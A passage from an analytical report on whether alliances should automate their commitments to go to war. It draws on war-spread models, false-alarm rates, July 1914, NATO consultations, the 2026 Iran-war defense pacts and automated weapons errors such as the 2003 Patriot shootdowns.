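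Some evidence suggests that outsiders need time to join a conflict. Corbetta and Dixon (2005), in *Danger Beyond Dyads*, cataloged how third parties took sides in disputes between 1946 and 2001. They found no third-party intervention in a sample of pairs of states whose only dispute had lasted a single day. They suspect that these disputes were too short for anyone to intervene, though one-day disputes may also be too minor to interest outsiders. In longer disputes, states often joined gradually, for example with statements or sanctions before they used force. An automatic trigger would skip all these steps, each of which gives mediators another opportunity.

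### Reliable allies and fast allies

To combine the two effects, suppose that a settlement keeps out the ally that was about to join but does not end the war. A partner then enters only if it is willing to fight and does so before mediation produces a settlement, so R becomes kp × r/(m + r). With k at 1.5 and mediation averaging ten days, the expected number of parties is as follows.

| Chance that a partner is willing to fight | Entries average five days | Entries average one minute |
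|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 | 4 |
| 60 percent | 2.5 | 10 |
| 90 percent | 10 | Limited only by the supply of allies |

Allies that are 90 percent reliable but take five days to respond produce wars of the same average size as allies that are 60 percent reliable and take one minute. An alliance that wants more reliability can therefore offset some of the extra spread by responding slowly. It might not lose much deterrence, because the attacker in the earlier game cared about whether B would fight, not exactly when. But a slow response is a serious weakness against an attacker who hopes to seize some territory and stop before help arrives.

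Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, use a related formula for the danger that a smaller war turns into one between great powers. They multiply the rate of smaller wars by the chance that great powers take opposing sides, the chance that this creates pressure to escalate, and the chance that de-escalation fails. No proxy war of the Cold War led to direct war between the superpowers, which Kempkey and her co-authors attribute partly to leaders having hours rather than seconds to decide. To use illustrative figures that are not from the paper, if faster machines reduced the success rate of de-escalation from 99 to 98 percent and the other factors stayed the same, the risk of a great-power war would double. Kempkey and her co-authors think AI might also improve crisis management enough to offset the harm.

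### False triggers across an alliance

Suppose each of NATO's 32 members runs its own system, with a 1 percent chance per year of a false trigger. If the systems fail independently, the chance that all of them get through the year without an error is 0.99 to the 32nd power, or about 72.5 percent. The chance that at least one fires by mistake is therefore about 27.5 percent in a year, and about 96 percent over ten years.

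Nobody knows the real error rate of such a system, and nuclear early warning is the closest comparison. Barrett and colleagues use figures showing that American systems produced between 43 and 255 low-level false alarms a year from 1977 to 1983. More serious ones occurred in only three of those years, at two a year. People checked the alarms, and no launch followed. Their model's median estimate of the yearly chance that the United States or Russia would launch missiles because of a false alarm is 0.9 percent, with a 90 percent range from 0.02 to 7 percent. An assumed error rate of 1 percent is therefore not absurd, but the true figure could be much higher or lower.

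The rate would probably also rise in a crisis. Barrett and his co-authors assume that both countries wait for satellites and radar to agree in calm periods but accept a warning from either one alone when tensions are high. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) estimated that a long crisis under a launch-on-warning policy would have about a 50 percent chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to set off an attack.

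If all 32 triggers rely on one satellite feed, and a bad reading sets off all of them, the yearly chance of any false trigger falls from 27 percent to 1 percent. But when one happens, 32 states fire at once. The expected number of mistaken responses is still 0.32 per year, and the rarer event is much worse because it would be harder for 32 governments to explain a simultaneous strike than for one government to apologize for a stray one.

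Sharing software also weakens cross-checks. If two independent systems each misread one incident in 100, they both misread the same incident only once in 10,000. If they run the same software, they may make the same mistakes, and both misread the same incident once in 100. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, warns that AI systems tend to be open to the same kinds of manipulation, and that much of the digital world depends on a few common components, such as the software library Log4j. An enemy who found a flaw in a shared component could set off or disable a whole alliance's triggers, so the allies would have to choose between compatible systems and independent ones.

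### How much deterrence would have to improve

More spread might be acceptable if automation prevented enough wars. Suppose the harm of a war is proportional to the number of parties, so that expected harm is proportional to the chance of war multiplied by the expected number of parties. If automation raises that number from 4 to 10, the chance of war must fall by more than 60 percent for expected harm to fall. An alliance that faced a 10 percent yearly risk of war would have to bring it below 4 percent.

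Wars that start by mistake count toward that limit. Even if the trigger deterred every deliberate attack, 32 independent systems would keep the yearly risk of war under 4 percent only if each had a false trigger rate below about 0.13 percent per year. The 1 percent assumed above is nearly eight times that rate. This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes every false trigger starts a war, when an enemy might accept an apology.

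Counting parties may also understate the harm of large wars. In *What Makes a World War?*, Ruggiero (2023) examined 2,436 international disputes from 1816 to 2014 and found that those involving many countries were much more likely to be extremely deadly. If harm grew with the square of the number of parties, the chance of war would have to fall by 92 percent.

A 60 percent reduction is a large effect to expect from a promise. *Alliances and Conflict, or Conflict and Alliances?* (2019) finds that alliances neither deter nor provoke attacks once the analysis accounts for why states form them. *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* finds signs that alliances deter attacks when the two sides have a recent history of conflict or alliances, and provoke them when they don't. Kempkey and colleagues cite Paul Huth's study of 58 cases in which great powers committed themselves to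 defending an ally. The adversary escalated despite the commitment in 41 percent of those cases.

Ruggiero's estimates are more favorable to deterrence. He built a model in which countries decide whether to attack and whether to join, and fitted it to the dispute data. In most periods, economic ties made outsiders less willing to join, so wars were smaller but attacks were more frequent. A trigger that made joining more certain should therefore lead to fewer attacks but larger wars. This trade-off does not always hold, however, because after the Cold War economic ties restrained both attackers and joiners.

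Wars have become rarer as alliances have multiplied. Jackson and Nei report that the average number of alliances per country rose from 2.5 before 1950 to 10.5 afterward. The number of wars per pair of countries was more than 90 percent lower in 1960–2000 than in 1820–1959, and the number per country was two thirds lower. Either decline would pass the 60 percent test if alliances had caused it, but Jackson and Nei attribute much of the decline to trade. In their theory, no network of alliances is both peaceful and stable without trade. All of this evidence concerns promises that governments could break, and nobody has measured how much better an unbreakable promise might deter.

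### Comparing the model with past wars

An average war size of 4 or 10 parties is large by historical standards. *Alliances as a necessary condition of multiparty wars* (2016) finds that between 1816 and 2007, wars almost never grew beyond two parties unless some of the states had alliances. Peace Science Digest's summary of this research counts 35 wars with more than two parties and 55 with only two, so nobody joined in about 61 percent of the wars.

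With k at 1.5, the model reproduces that share when p is about 0.29, which makes R about 0.43 and gives the average war 1.8 parties besides the attacker. From there, raising p by ten points increases the average only to 2.4, and a 27 percent drop in the chance of war would offset that increase. The jump from 4 to 10 occurs only because R was already close to 1. A modest improvement in reliability might therefore be fairly safe, but a fully automatic trigger would push p toward 1, far past the point at which chains can grow without limit. The historical record may also make allies look less willing to fight than they were, because attackers tend to avoid victims whose allies they expect to fight.

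The model also assumes that each ally chooses independently, which is wrong for the most powerful states. Corbetta and Dixon confirmed an earlier finding that major powers draw one another into conflicts. These linked choices make large wars more common. Suppose p is 0.4 in half of all crises and 0.6 in the other half. The average size is then 2.5 in the first half and 10 in the second. The overall average is 6.25, compared with 4 if p were always 0.5.

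Overlapping alliances, by contrast, can limit how far a war spreads. With 10.5 alliances per country, k would be 9.5, and chains could keep growing once p exceeded 11 percent. That has not happened since 1950. One reason is that the count includes pacts that only require consultation. Another is that modern alliances form large regional blocs, so most of a new entrant's partners are already in the war or have already had the chance to join. An attack on one member could bring in 31 others very quickly, but the spread could then stop. Any further spread would be mainly through states that also have commitments outside the bloc, or through the enemy's allies.

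### When weapons set the pace

The one-minute entry time is the model's most doubtful number. Entry time includes both the decision and the time the forces need to act, and automation may shorten only the decision. Suppose B's cabinet takes five days to decide, and B can help only by shipping a brigade, which takes another ten days. If mediation again averages ten days, diplomats have a 78 percent chance of reaching a settlement within those 15 days. An instant decision would reduce that to 63 percent. If B instead has missiles within range, diplomats have only the cabinet's five days, and an instant decision would reduce their chance from 39 percent to almost zero.

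Nuclear war is fast mainly because missiles arrive quickly. Barrett et al. estimate that leaders would have up to half an hour to decide after the launch of a land-based intercontinental missile, and almost no time if a submarine fired from near the coast. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* puts an American president's decision time at between zero and 20 minutes. Having a computer decide in one second would not delay the enemy's missiles. A country whose forces can survive the first strike can wait for more evidence and retaliate afterward, and an ally that isn't under attack has even less reason to hurry.

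Moving weapons can provide more time than changing who decides. In calculations by Barrett and his co-authors, moving missile submarines far from the other country's coast lowers the median yearly risk of accidental nuclear war from 0.9 to 0.5 percent if one country does it and to 0.3 percent if both do. Wallace and colleagues had already urged the superpowers in 1986 to dismantle weapons with short flight times.

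Fast decisions matter most when weapons act almost instantly or are already close to their targets, as in cyber conflict or an exchange of drones and rockets across a border. Even in cyber conflict, Lohn explains, a single action can take seconds, but planning an operation takes much longer because people have to weigh its political and technical consequences. Finding a weakness in the enemy's software also takes time, although AI is shortening that work. In the earlier example, C could probably disable X's drone network within minutes only because it had broken into the network beforehand.

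These limits make a flash war less likely between distant armies, but an alliance enters a war as soon as its fastest weapon attacks. An ally whose brigade takes ten days to arrive may have a cyber unit that can attack in one minute. Once that unit has attacked, the enemy may strike back at the ally long before the brigade arrives. If the cyberattack also disrupts early-warning computers, the enemy may mistake it for preparation for a nuclear strike.

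How fast such a unit may act is partly a political choice. Lohn argues that the pace of larger cyber operations depends mostly on how willing governments are to delegate decisions, and that fear of an enemy's AI may speed up delegation more than better technology does. A government that wrongly believed its rival had automated its response could needlessly give up its own mediation window.

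## The historical record: how governments have honored alliances

Over the past two centuries, governments have kept their promises to allies in roughly two thirds of the wars in which those promises applied. Those that do help may take weeks to decide, and then send less than their ally hoped for. An automatic trigger could therefore change more than it would if allies nearly always fought as soon as a treaty required it.

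### What the treaties require

A defense treaty has to define a triggering event and a response, and some nineteenth-century governments specified both. Germany and Austria-Hungary agreed in 1879 that if Russia attacked one of them, the other would help with its whole military strength. The military convention that France and Russia drew up in 1892 went further by requiring both countries to mobilize all their forces, without consulting each other, at the first news that Germany or one of its allies had mobilized. Mobilizing meant calling up reservists and moving them toward the frontier. The convention also set the number of troops to be used against Germany at 1.3 million French and 700,000 to 800,000 Russians.

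Few treaties have come closer to an automatic trigger than the Franco-Russian military convention of 1892. Read literally, it could have made France prepare for a European war because of an Austrian quarrel in the Balkans. The two general staffs later softened it, agreeing that a German mobilization would still oblige both countries to act at once, but that they would consult first if only Austria-Hungary or Italy mobilized.

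| Agreement | Event | What an ally must do |
|---|---|---|
| Germany and Austria-Hungary, 1879 | Russia attacks either one | Fight with its whole strength |
| France and Russia, 1892 | Germany or one of its allies mobilizes | Mobilize at once, without consulting |
| Rio Treaty (the Americas), 1947 | Armed attack on a member | Help, but use force only if it consents |
| NATO, 1949 | Armed attack within the treaty area | Take "such action as it deems necessary" |
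| European Union, since 2009 | Armed aggression on a member's territory | Aid by all means in its power, with allowances for neutral members |
| Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and Turkey, 2026 | Armed attack on any of the three | Treat it as an attack on all |

A promise to treat an attack on one ally as an attack on all leaves open how each ally will respond. This was true even of the European Union's mutual-defense clause, which is worded more strongly than NATO's. When France invoked the clause after the Paris terrorist attacks of November 2015, the French government had to negotiate with each partner separately over what that partner would contribute.

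American treaties are especially loose. Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a report for Norway's defense research institute, notes that almost all two-country American defense treaties require each side only to act against the common danger "in accordance with its constitutional processes", without specifying when, how or on what scale. President Dwight Eisenhower, whose government signed many American defense treaties in the 1950s, took particular care to avoid tighter commitments. The treaties of 1879 and 1892 would be easier to automate than any of these American ones.

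### How often allies fight

Two of the first statistical studies of alliances, from the 1980s, found that states joined their allies in war only 27 and 23 percent of the time. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, suspected that these figures counted many states as breaking promises they had never made. Some treaties require only consultation or neutrality, and others apply only to certain enemies or regions. When India and Pakistan fought in 1971, for example, both the United States and Pakistan belonged to the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, but the American commitment covered only communist aggression.

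Leeds and her co-authors read each treaty and kept only the wars that met its *casus foederis*, the conditions under which its obligations applied. They counted a promise as honored if the ally did what the text required, whether that was to fight or to stay neutral. By this standard, states kept 74.5 percent of their promises between 1816 and 1944.

Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, examined why governments broke their promises in the remaining quarter of cases. Governments were more likely to break a promise if their power or political system had changed since they made it. Major powers broke promises more often than minor ones, and democracies less often than other states. Many broken promises came from governments whose circumstances no longer matched the treaty, and an automatic trigger would carry out the old promise anyway unless someone updated it. However,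 an attacker would no longer gain by waiting for a government friendlier to it to take office in the allied country.

*Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (2018), by Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann, applied the same approach to the years from 1816 to 2003 and found a much lower rate of compliance. States honored 66 percent of their commitments before 1945, 22 percent afterward, and 50 percent over the whole period. For defense pacts alone, the overall figure was 41 percent. Storm's count of the cases implies that allies honored about 36 of 59 calls under defense pacts before 1945 and 6 of 43 afterward.

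The coding rules explain part of this apparent collapse. A case enters the data only if a war between states kills at least 500 people in battle within a year. An ally counts as having fought only if it contributed at least 1,000 troops or lost at least 100. Help below that threshold counts as a broken promise. Every treaty that a war activates is a separate case, so one war involving a large alliance can add many failures.

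In *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) re-examined over two hundred years of wars using updated data and several alternative rules. They estimate that states fulfilled about two thirds of the alliances that a war invoked. This is probably the best single figure for the whole period. They also find lower reliability after 1945, particularly in alliances of more than two states, but trace it to a small number of closely related cases. The post-1945 figure is based on too few independent wars to show that allies have become less reliable.

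Storm is especially critical of how Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's method treats the United States, which it counts as having kept none of its promises after 1945. She finds only five cases in which a war triggered an American defense commitment. One is the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, when China shelled islands held by Taiwan. The US Navy escorted Taiwanese supply ships, the United States sent more aircraft and missiles, and the crisis eased without an invasion. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count this as a failure because American forces did not join the fighting. An automatic trigger built on the same definition of keeping a promise would have ordered an attack on China.

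Two more of the five cases come from the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras. The United States had promised to defend both countries. Ministers can call for a ceasefire, roughly as the American states did together, but a program required to defend each side would have valid orders to fight both. Allies could write an exception for this case if they anticipated it.

### The alliances that nobody tests

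All these rates come from alliances that failed to prevent a war. An enemy that expects an ally to fight has a reason to attack a different country, so the most credible alliances rarely appear in the data. According to Storm, wars tested 53 percent of the defense alliances in force between 1816 and 1944, but only 19 percent of those in force between 1945 and 2003. NATO's invocation of Article 5 after the attacks of September 2001 is not in the data because the attackers were not a state.

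The distortion can be large. Suppose that 50 alliances are firm, with a 95 percent chance that the allies would fight, and 50 are weak, with a 40 percent chance. Their average reliability is 67.5 percent. If enemies attack 2 percent of the firm alliances (one) and 20 percent of the weak ones (ten), the historical record would show a reliability of about 45 percent.

Selection effects can also make an alliance look more reliable than it is. The political scientists Nieman and Gibler argue that alliances in peaceful regions seldom break because they seldom have to act. In their view, democracies look like better allies because they tend to be in such regions, not necessarily because their promises are stronger.

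The case for automation depends on whether enemies doubt an ally's promise, and average rates of honoring alliances are only a rough guide to that. In the deterrence game described earlier, the chance that B would fight had to be above 37.5 percent to hold X back. Allies that keep their promises two-thirds of the time would exceed that threshold without automation, although the game's payoffs were invented and a real attacker judges one particular ally. An enemy relying on France's average record would have misjudged it twice. France fought beside Russia in 1914, according to a column on defense pacts in the news site Semafor, but abandoned Czechoslovakia in 1938.

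The same bias would affect any future record of automatic triggers. A trigger that deterred every attack would never fire, so its successes would go unrecorded, while every false activation would be widely reported.

### July 1914

The outbreak of the First World War is the closest historical case of governments carrying out responses they had prepared in advance. Within eight days, a dispute between two European states had grown into a war among seven, and military plans determined much of the order of events.

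| Date in 1914 | Event | Days since the assassination |
|---|---|---|
| 28 June | A Bosnian Serb assassin kills Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne | 0 |
| 5–6 July | Germany promises to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia | 7–8 |
| 23 July | Austria-Hungary gives Serbia a 48-hour ultimatum | 25 |
| 25 July | Serbia accepts most of the demands, and Austria-Hungary breaks off relations | 27 |
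| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia | 30 |
| 30 July | Russia orders general mobilization | 32 |
| 31 July | Germany gives Russia 12 hours to stop mobilizing and asks France to declare its neutrality within 18 | 33 |
| 1 August | France and Germany order mobilization, and Germany declares war on Russia | 34 |
| 3 August | Germany declares war on France | 36 |
| 4 August | Germany invades Belgium, and Britain declares war on Germany | 37 |

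For more than three weeks after the assassination, little happened in public while Austria-Hungary secured German support and wrote its demands. Other governments could not begin serious mediation until they had seen the ultimatum. That left five days before the first declaration of war and another four before Germany declared war on Russia.

Austria-Hungary used the 48-hour limit on its ultimatum to Serbia to leave Russia, Britain and France almost no time to agree on a common position, and it refused to extend the deadline. The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, proposed a conference of four powers on 26 July, but Germany declined.

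A better opportunity came on the morning of 28 July, when the German emperor, Wilhelm II, read Serbia's reply. He concluded that it had removed every reason for war, and suggested that Austria-Hungary occupy Belgrade, just across the border, and hold it as security while the two sides negotiated. This became known as the "Halt in Belgrade" proposal. His chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, sent it to Vienna only that evening, after Austria-Hungary had declared war. He also left out Wilhelm's view that war was no longer necessary, and told his ambassador not to give the impression that Germany wanted to hold its ally back.

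Grey independently made a similar suggestion on 29 July. Early the next morning Bethmann Hollweg finally pressed Vienna to accept mediation, but the Austrians had given no clear answer when Russia mobilized that afternoon. Mediation came about a day too late, and a German official had deliberately wasted much of that day.

### Did the timetables cause the war?

Mobilization in 1914 depended on railways. Germany's plan scheduled about 11,000 trains to move more than three million men. The German staff expected to fight France and Russia at the same time, and wanted to defeat France in about six weeks while Russia was still assembling its forces. Each day of Russian preparation therefore left Germany less time to defeat France.

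The German plan also required invading neutral Belgium as part of mobilization. Its first moves included seizing the fortified Belgian city of Liège, whose railways the invasion needed, within days of the mobilization order. Russia, France and Austria-Hungary, by contrast, could mobilize and then keep their armies behind the border.

The British historian A. J. P. Taylor based his explanation of the war on these schedules in *War by Time-Table* (1969). In his account, no government had decided on a European war. They mobilized as a threat, as they had made threats in earlier crises, and found that their plans turned mobilization into an attack. Each general staff had designed its timetable for speed, so none could pause without falling behind. The governments Taylor describes resemble allies that have installed automatic triggers without understanding how the triggers interact.

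Marc Trachtenberg, an American historian, replied in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990) that political leaders had understood what they were doing. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, knew that general mobilization would very probably bring war with Germany, but he recommended it because he had come to believe war was unavoidable and did not want Russia to start late. Tsar Nicholas II, who also knew the risk, approved the order on 29 July, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from Wilhelm, and approved it again the following afternoon.

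The conduct of the other allies supports Trachtenberg. On 30 July, France ordered its frontier troops to stay about ten kilometers from the German border so that a clash between patrols could not start a war. Italy was allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary but declared neutrality, arguing that the treaty covered only defensive wars. No treaty obliged Britain to fight for France, and its cabinet remained divided until Germany threatened Belgium. If the system had been automatic, Italy would have had to enter on Germany's side or show that its trigger had not been met. Britain might have stayed out or committed much earlier.

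Taylor's argument is stronger on what leaders could still do after they had made their choice. On the evening of 1 August, a misleading telegram from London suggested that Britain and France might stay out if Germany fought only Russia. Wilhelm wanted to send the whole army east. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told him that nobody could improvise such a movement. Germany had stopped updating its plan for a mainly eastern war the year before. Wilhelm halted the division about to enter Luxembourg, but its officers had to call back a small party that had already crossed the border. Later that night London corrected the misunderstanding, and Wilhelm let the invasion go ahead.

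Trachtenberg is probably right about responsibility, since leaders knew the likely result and several stopped to reconsider. But the plans had removed the options that a frightened leader would have wanted at the last moment. An automatic trigger would make this problem worse by also removing the chance to pause and reconsider. The tsar's cancellation gained less than a day and did not save the peace, but it was possible only because the order still needed his approval.

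The case also offers little support for the view that firm commitments deter war. The main alliances were public knowledge, even if some terms were secret, and German leaders expected France to support Russia. They took the risk anyway, partly because they hoped Russia would back down and partly because some preferred a war in 1914 to one in 1917, when Russia would be stronger. They most misjudged Britain, whose position was the least certain. An automatic British commitment might have deterred them, or it might have emboldened France and Russia.

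### How long allies take to consult

A modern alliance may take weeks to confirm a defense commitment even when nobody doubts that an ally deserves help. NATO provisionally invoked Article 5 in September 2001 and confirmed the decision 20 days later. The delay did little harm because no army was advancing and the United States was still preparing its own response. American and British forces began bombing Afghanistan on 7 October, in an operation that NATO did not command.

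Consultation under Article 4 is much faster. During the night of 9–10 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace. Poland asked for consultations on 10 September, and the allies' ambassadors met the same day. On 12 September, NATO announced Eastern Sentry, an operation that brought more fighter jets and air defenses to its eastern border. On 19 September, three Russian fighters spent about 12 minutes in Estonian airspace. Estonia asked for consultations that day, and the allies met on 23 September.

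| Incident | First formal step | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the United States, 11 September 2001 | Provisional use of Article 5 after 1 day | Confirmation after 21 days |
| Drones over Poland, 10 September 2025 | Article 4 meeting the same day | New air operation after 2 days |
| Fighters over Estonia, 19 September 2025 | Request for consultation the same day | Article 4 meeting after 4 days |

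Article 4 works within hours or days mainly because holding a meeting commits nobody to fight. Attribution was also simpler in 2025, since the drones came from a known direction and Poland could examine the wreckage. The allies still disagreed over whether Russia had sent them deliberately. They could strengthen the border without settling that question, but retaliation would have required them to at least assume an answer.

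Allied aircraft shot at drones over Poland before the allies met, because commanders already had the authority to defend the airspace. NATO has since been adding automated defenses on its eastern border. Governments had in effect separated the decision to stop a weapon from the decision to join a war. They can make the first decision faster without rushing the second, as long as the defenses keep an ally from losing territory while its partners talk.

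Four incidents, counting the missiles that landed in Poland in November 2026, are too few to establish how long allies typically take to enter a war, and no NATO ally entered a war with Russia after any of them. They show how quickly allies consult when the attack is limited and the attacker can stop, but not how quickly the same governments would act if tanks crossed the border.

### Defense pacts in the Iran war

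A new alliance faced a harder test when the United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. Saudi Arabia and Pakistan had signed a pact on 17 September 2025 that treats aggression against one as aggression against both. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones that hit Gulf states, including Saudi Arabia, so the pact, read literally, now applied.

Pakistan did not go to war. It condemned the attacks on Iran as well as those on the Gulf states, according to Umer Karim's *Heightened Threats Test the Pakistani-Saudi Defense Pact*, published by AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf. Pakistan warned Iran that further strikes might activate the pact, so it treated activation as still undecided. On 11 April, six weeks into the war, it sent Saudi Arabia a squadron of fighter jets, air-defense units, drones and thousands of soldiers.

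Iranian negotiators arrived in Pakistan that day for talks with the United States, and the Saudi defense ministry announced the deployment while they were there. Karim thinks the jets probably never fought Iran. Their presence still changed Iran's calculations, because any attack on Saudi Arabia now risked killing Pakistanis. Deploying the jets was a much weaker commitment than a promise to strike back, but it works similarly to Schelling's small force with no means of retreat. Shortly afterward, Saudi Arabia announced $3 billion in financial aid for Pakistan.

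An automatic trigger that followed the pact's wording would have put Pakistan at war with Iran after the first confirmed Iranian strike on Saudi soil. Pakistan could then hardly have hosted the talks in April or brokered the interim deal between the United States and Iran in June. Pakistan's discretion delayed its own entry and kept a mediator available. But Saudi Arabia had to absorb attacks for weeks before much Pakistani help arrived, and an enemy could conclude that the pact's strongest sentence was not meant seriously.

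The victims also had reasons for restraint. TRT World, a Turkish broadcaster, reported that Gulf governments insisted the war was not their conflict even as Iranian weapons struck their airports, ports and oil facilities. NATO's rules protect that choice by requiring the victim to request help or consent to it. A trigger that responded to the attack alone would let an ally widen a war that the victim was trying to stay out of.

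On 7 August the two countries signed a broader agreement with Turkey, the Mecca pact, under which an armed attack on one of the three counts as an attack on all. The next test came from the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen and had been attacking Saudi Arabia with drones and missiles. On 9 September Pakistan's defense minister, Khawaja Asif, promised to honor the pact if there was aggression and said there should be "no ambiguity about this", according to Business Standard's *Pakistan pledges to honour security pact if Saudi Arabia attacked* (2026). But later that month Pakistan first took the matter up with Iran, The Express Tribune's *Defence pact binds Pakistan, Saudi Arabia* (2026) reported.

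The nearest thing to a formal invocation followed on 5 October, when the three governments agreed at an emergency meeting in Riyadh to carry out their collective defense commitments immediately and to send forces to Saudi Arabia rapidly. The New Indian Express' *Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Turkiye move to deploy forces in Gulf country* (2026) pointed out that their statement gave no troop numbers or dates and did not name the Houthis. Leaving out the attacker's name let them help Saudi Arabia without deciding whether Iran shared the blame. A program would have had to identify the attacker, because it would need a target to strike.

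Pakistan's military confirmed three days later that it was deploying troops (Imran, 2026, *Pakistan military confirms deployment of forces to Saudi Arabia under Makkah pact*). Turkey moved more slowly. Its parliament approved the treaty in November by 279 votes to 119, over objections that it could drag the country into regional wars. President Recep Tayyip Erdogan completed ratification on 27 November, 53 days after the meeting that promised rapid deployment. Turkish officials were still considering military aid and insisted that their troops would not fight in Yemen, according to The Straits Times' *Pakistan, Turkey pledge to support Saudi Arabia against Houthi attacks* (2026).

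Another Pakistani contingent left at the end of November with orders to work inside Saudi territory. The Jerusalem Post's *Pakistan gives joint defense agreement teeth as troops deployed to Saudi Arabia* notes that Pakistan had ruled out attacking the Houthis inside Yemen. Karim had written in October that Pakistan was supporting Saudi retaliation there. Both accounts can be true if Pakistan protects Saudi bases and leaves the strikes to the Saudis. This would keep Pakistan out of the fighting in Yemen while freeing Saudi forces to take part in it.

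A database that counted only full participation might record these responses as broken promises, though neither Saudi Arabia nor its allies described them that way. The allies gave some help without going to war, then adjusted it as the danger grew. An automatic trigger could include intermediate levels of help, but its designers would have had to foresee an attack by a movement that the allies did not want to name, during a war that one of them was trying to end.

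How well discretion served deterrence is harder to judge. Houthi attacks continued through November despite the pact. The Houthis may have correctly expected Turkey and Pakistan to stay out of Yemen, in which case a firmer rule might have deterred them. But they had already fought Saudi Arabia for years, and a threat of more air strikes may have mattered little to them. The case is stronger evidence that discretion can limit a war's spread than that it causes deterrence to fail.

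### When fighting outpaces bargaining

These governments had time to bargain because their survival did not depend on an answer within the hour. In *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg argues that military AI could leave allies less time to do so. He notes that allies have different interests and different tolerance for risk, so they normally reach decisions through negotiation and compromise. A single government faces the same fast-moving enemy but does not have to persuade partners.

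The pressure can come from an ally's own technology. Lin-Greenberg describes a US exercise in which a space sensor detected a simulated enemy ship but could not identify it. The network automatically directed another sensor to look more closely, and an AI system then selected the best weapon and passed the target to a nearby destroyer. If such a network detected mobile missile launchers leaving their base, allies would have to decide on a response before the launchers dispersed and became hard to find. Faster sensors give leaders earlier warning, but the chance to act may pass before they can agree.

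Enemy systems can shorten the time further. Autonomous weapons put no soldiers at risk, so leaders may order operations they would otherwise avoid, and AI may help them plan the next move sooner. Kempkey and colleagues add that faster decisions could take away some of the time great powers once had to restrain the smaller states they supported. During the Cold War, a great power could delay supplies or quietly refuse a request while it talked to its rival.

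Lin-Greenberg also expects allies to disagree about how far to trust AI. In a 2018 survey he cites, 43 percent of people in Turkey and 40 percent in Poland trusted AI, compared with 25 percent in the United States and 13 percent in Japan. The figures are old and measure general attitudes rather than ministers' judgment of a military system, but they suggest that one alliance could include some governments ready to act on a computer's warning and others that want people to check it first. An enemy could widen this divide with fabricated recordings of an allied leader threatening to stay out of a war or planning to drag the others into one.

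He uses this to argue for faster procedures and shared standards, not for automatic entry into wars. A trigger would be the most drastic solution to his timing problem, because it would move the whole negotiation into peacetime. Allies could instead agree beforehand on a few limited measures, such as sharing radar data or sending air defenses, and leave the decision to attack to their ministers. The deployments to Saudi Arabia suggest that governments already agree more easily on such measures.

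His prediction remains largely theoretical. Missile and drone attacks came fast in the Iran war, but Pakistan and Turkey still took weeks to decide what to do, because distant allies did not have to respond as quickly as the strikes came. The argument applies better to an ally whose own forces are within range, or whose help would be useless after the first day. Estonia, for example, has more reason to worry about slow decisions in NATO than Saudi Arabia has to worry about slow decisions in the Turkish parliament.

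Automation on the enemy's side could also slow the allies' decision. Lin-Greenberg asks what a government should do if a rival blames an attack by an autonomous weapon on a flawed algorithm. Existing law and military doctrine give little guidance. The attack may have been an accident that calls for compensation, but accepting a false excuse invites another attack. Wreckage and flight paths could show where the weapon came from, but the allies might need access to the rival's software and records to establish whether anyone had meant it to attack.

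## Automated responses that militaries already use

Governments still decide for themselves whether to fight for an ally, but their armed forces have delegated smaller decisions to machines for decades. That record is good evidence of what kinds of mistakes the machines make and when people catch them, but much weaker evidence of how a war would spread.

### Patriot batteries in 2003

Patriot is an American air-defense system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them by how they fly, and launches missiles at those it identifies as threats. In semi-automatic mode the crew must approve each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless the crew stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

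The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. Patriot's computer classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. A British inquiry found that the criteria for this category covered many missiles used around the world and did not fit the threat from Iraq. The Patriot crew sent the aircraft a coded radio challenge and got no answer, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They could not ask headquarters whether a friendly jet was due because the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived. They had about a minute to decide, believed the missile was heading for them, and fired.

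The crew did approve that launch, but their approval added little protection because they had only the computer's label and a silent radio to base it on.

On 2 April 2003, a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 without anyone deciding to fire. By Scharre's account, the system was tracking a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of interference between radars. The launchers were on standby and could not fire. Headquarters then told the battery to make them ready, which the crew understood as a precaution. But the system was still in automatic mode, and it launched two missiles as soon as it could. The German mobilization plan of 1914 had a similar flaw, because it turned a preparatory step into an attack.

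Patriot batteries also engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the invasion, apparently successfully each time. Two of their eleven engagements, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the batteries made only about one fatal error per 20,000 flights. When real threats are rare, even a small error rate can make a large share of responses wrong. The problem would be worse for a trigger monitoring a border in peacetime, when nearly everything it detected would be harmless.

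### False alarms of a nuclear attack

Early-warning systems have a longer record of errors, and people had more information to check them against. Between 1977 and 1984, American systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms, about one every two and a half days. Each led duty officers to hold a "missile display conference", in which they compared reports from different sensors. If they could not explain the warning, a second conference brought in senior commanders, who could start preparing forces. A third would have included the president, but no alarm led to one.

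On 9 November 1979, screens at several American command centers falsely showed a massive Soviet missile attack because someone had fed a training scenario into the live warning system. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, learned that the sensors had detected no missiles, and ended the alert within minutes.

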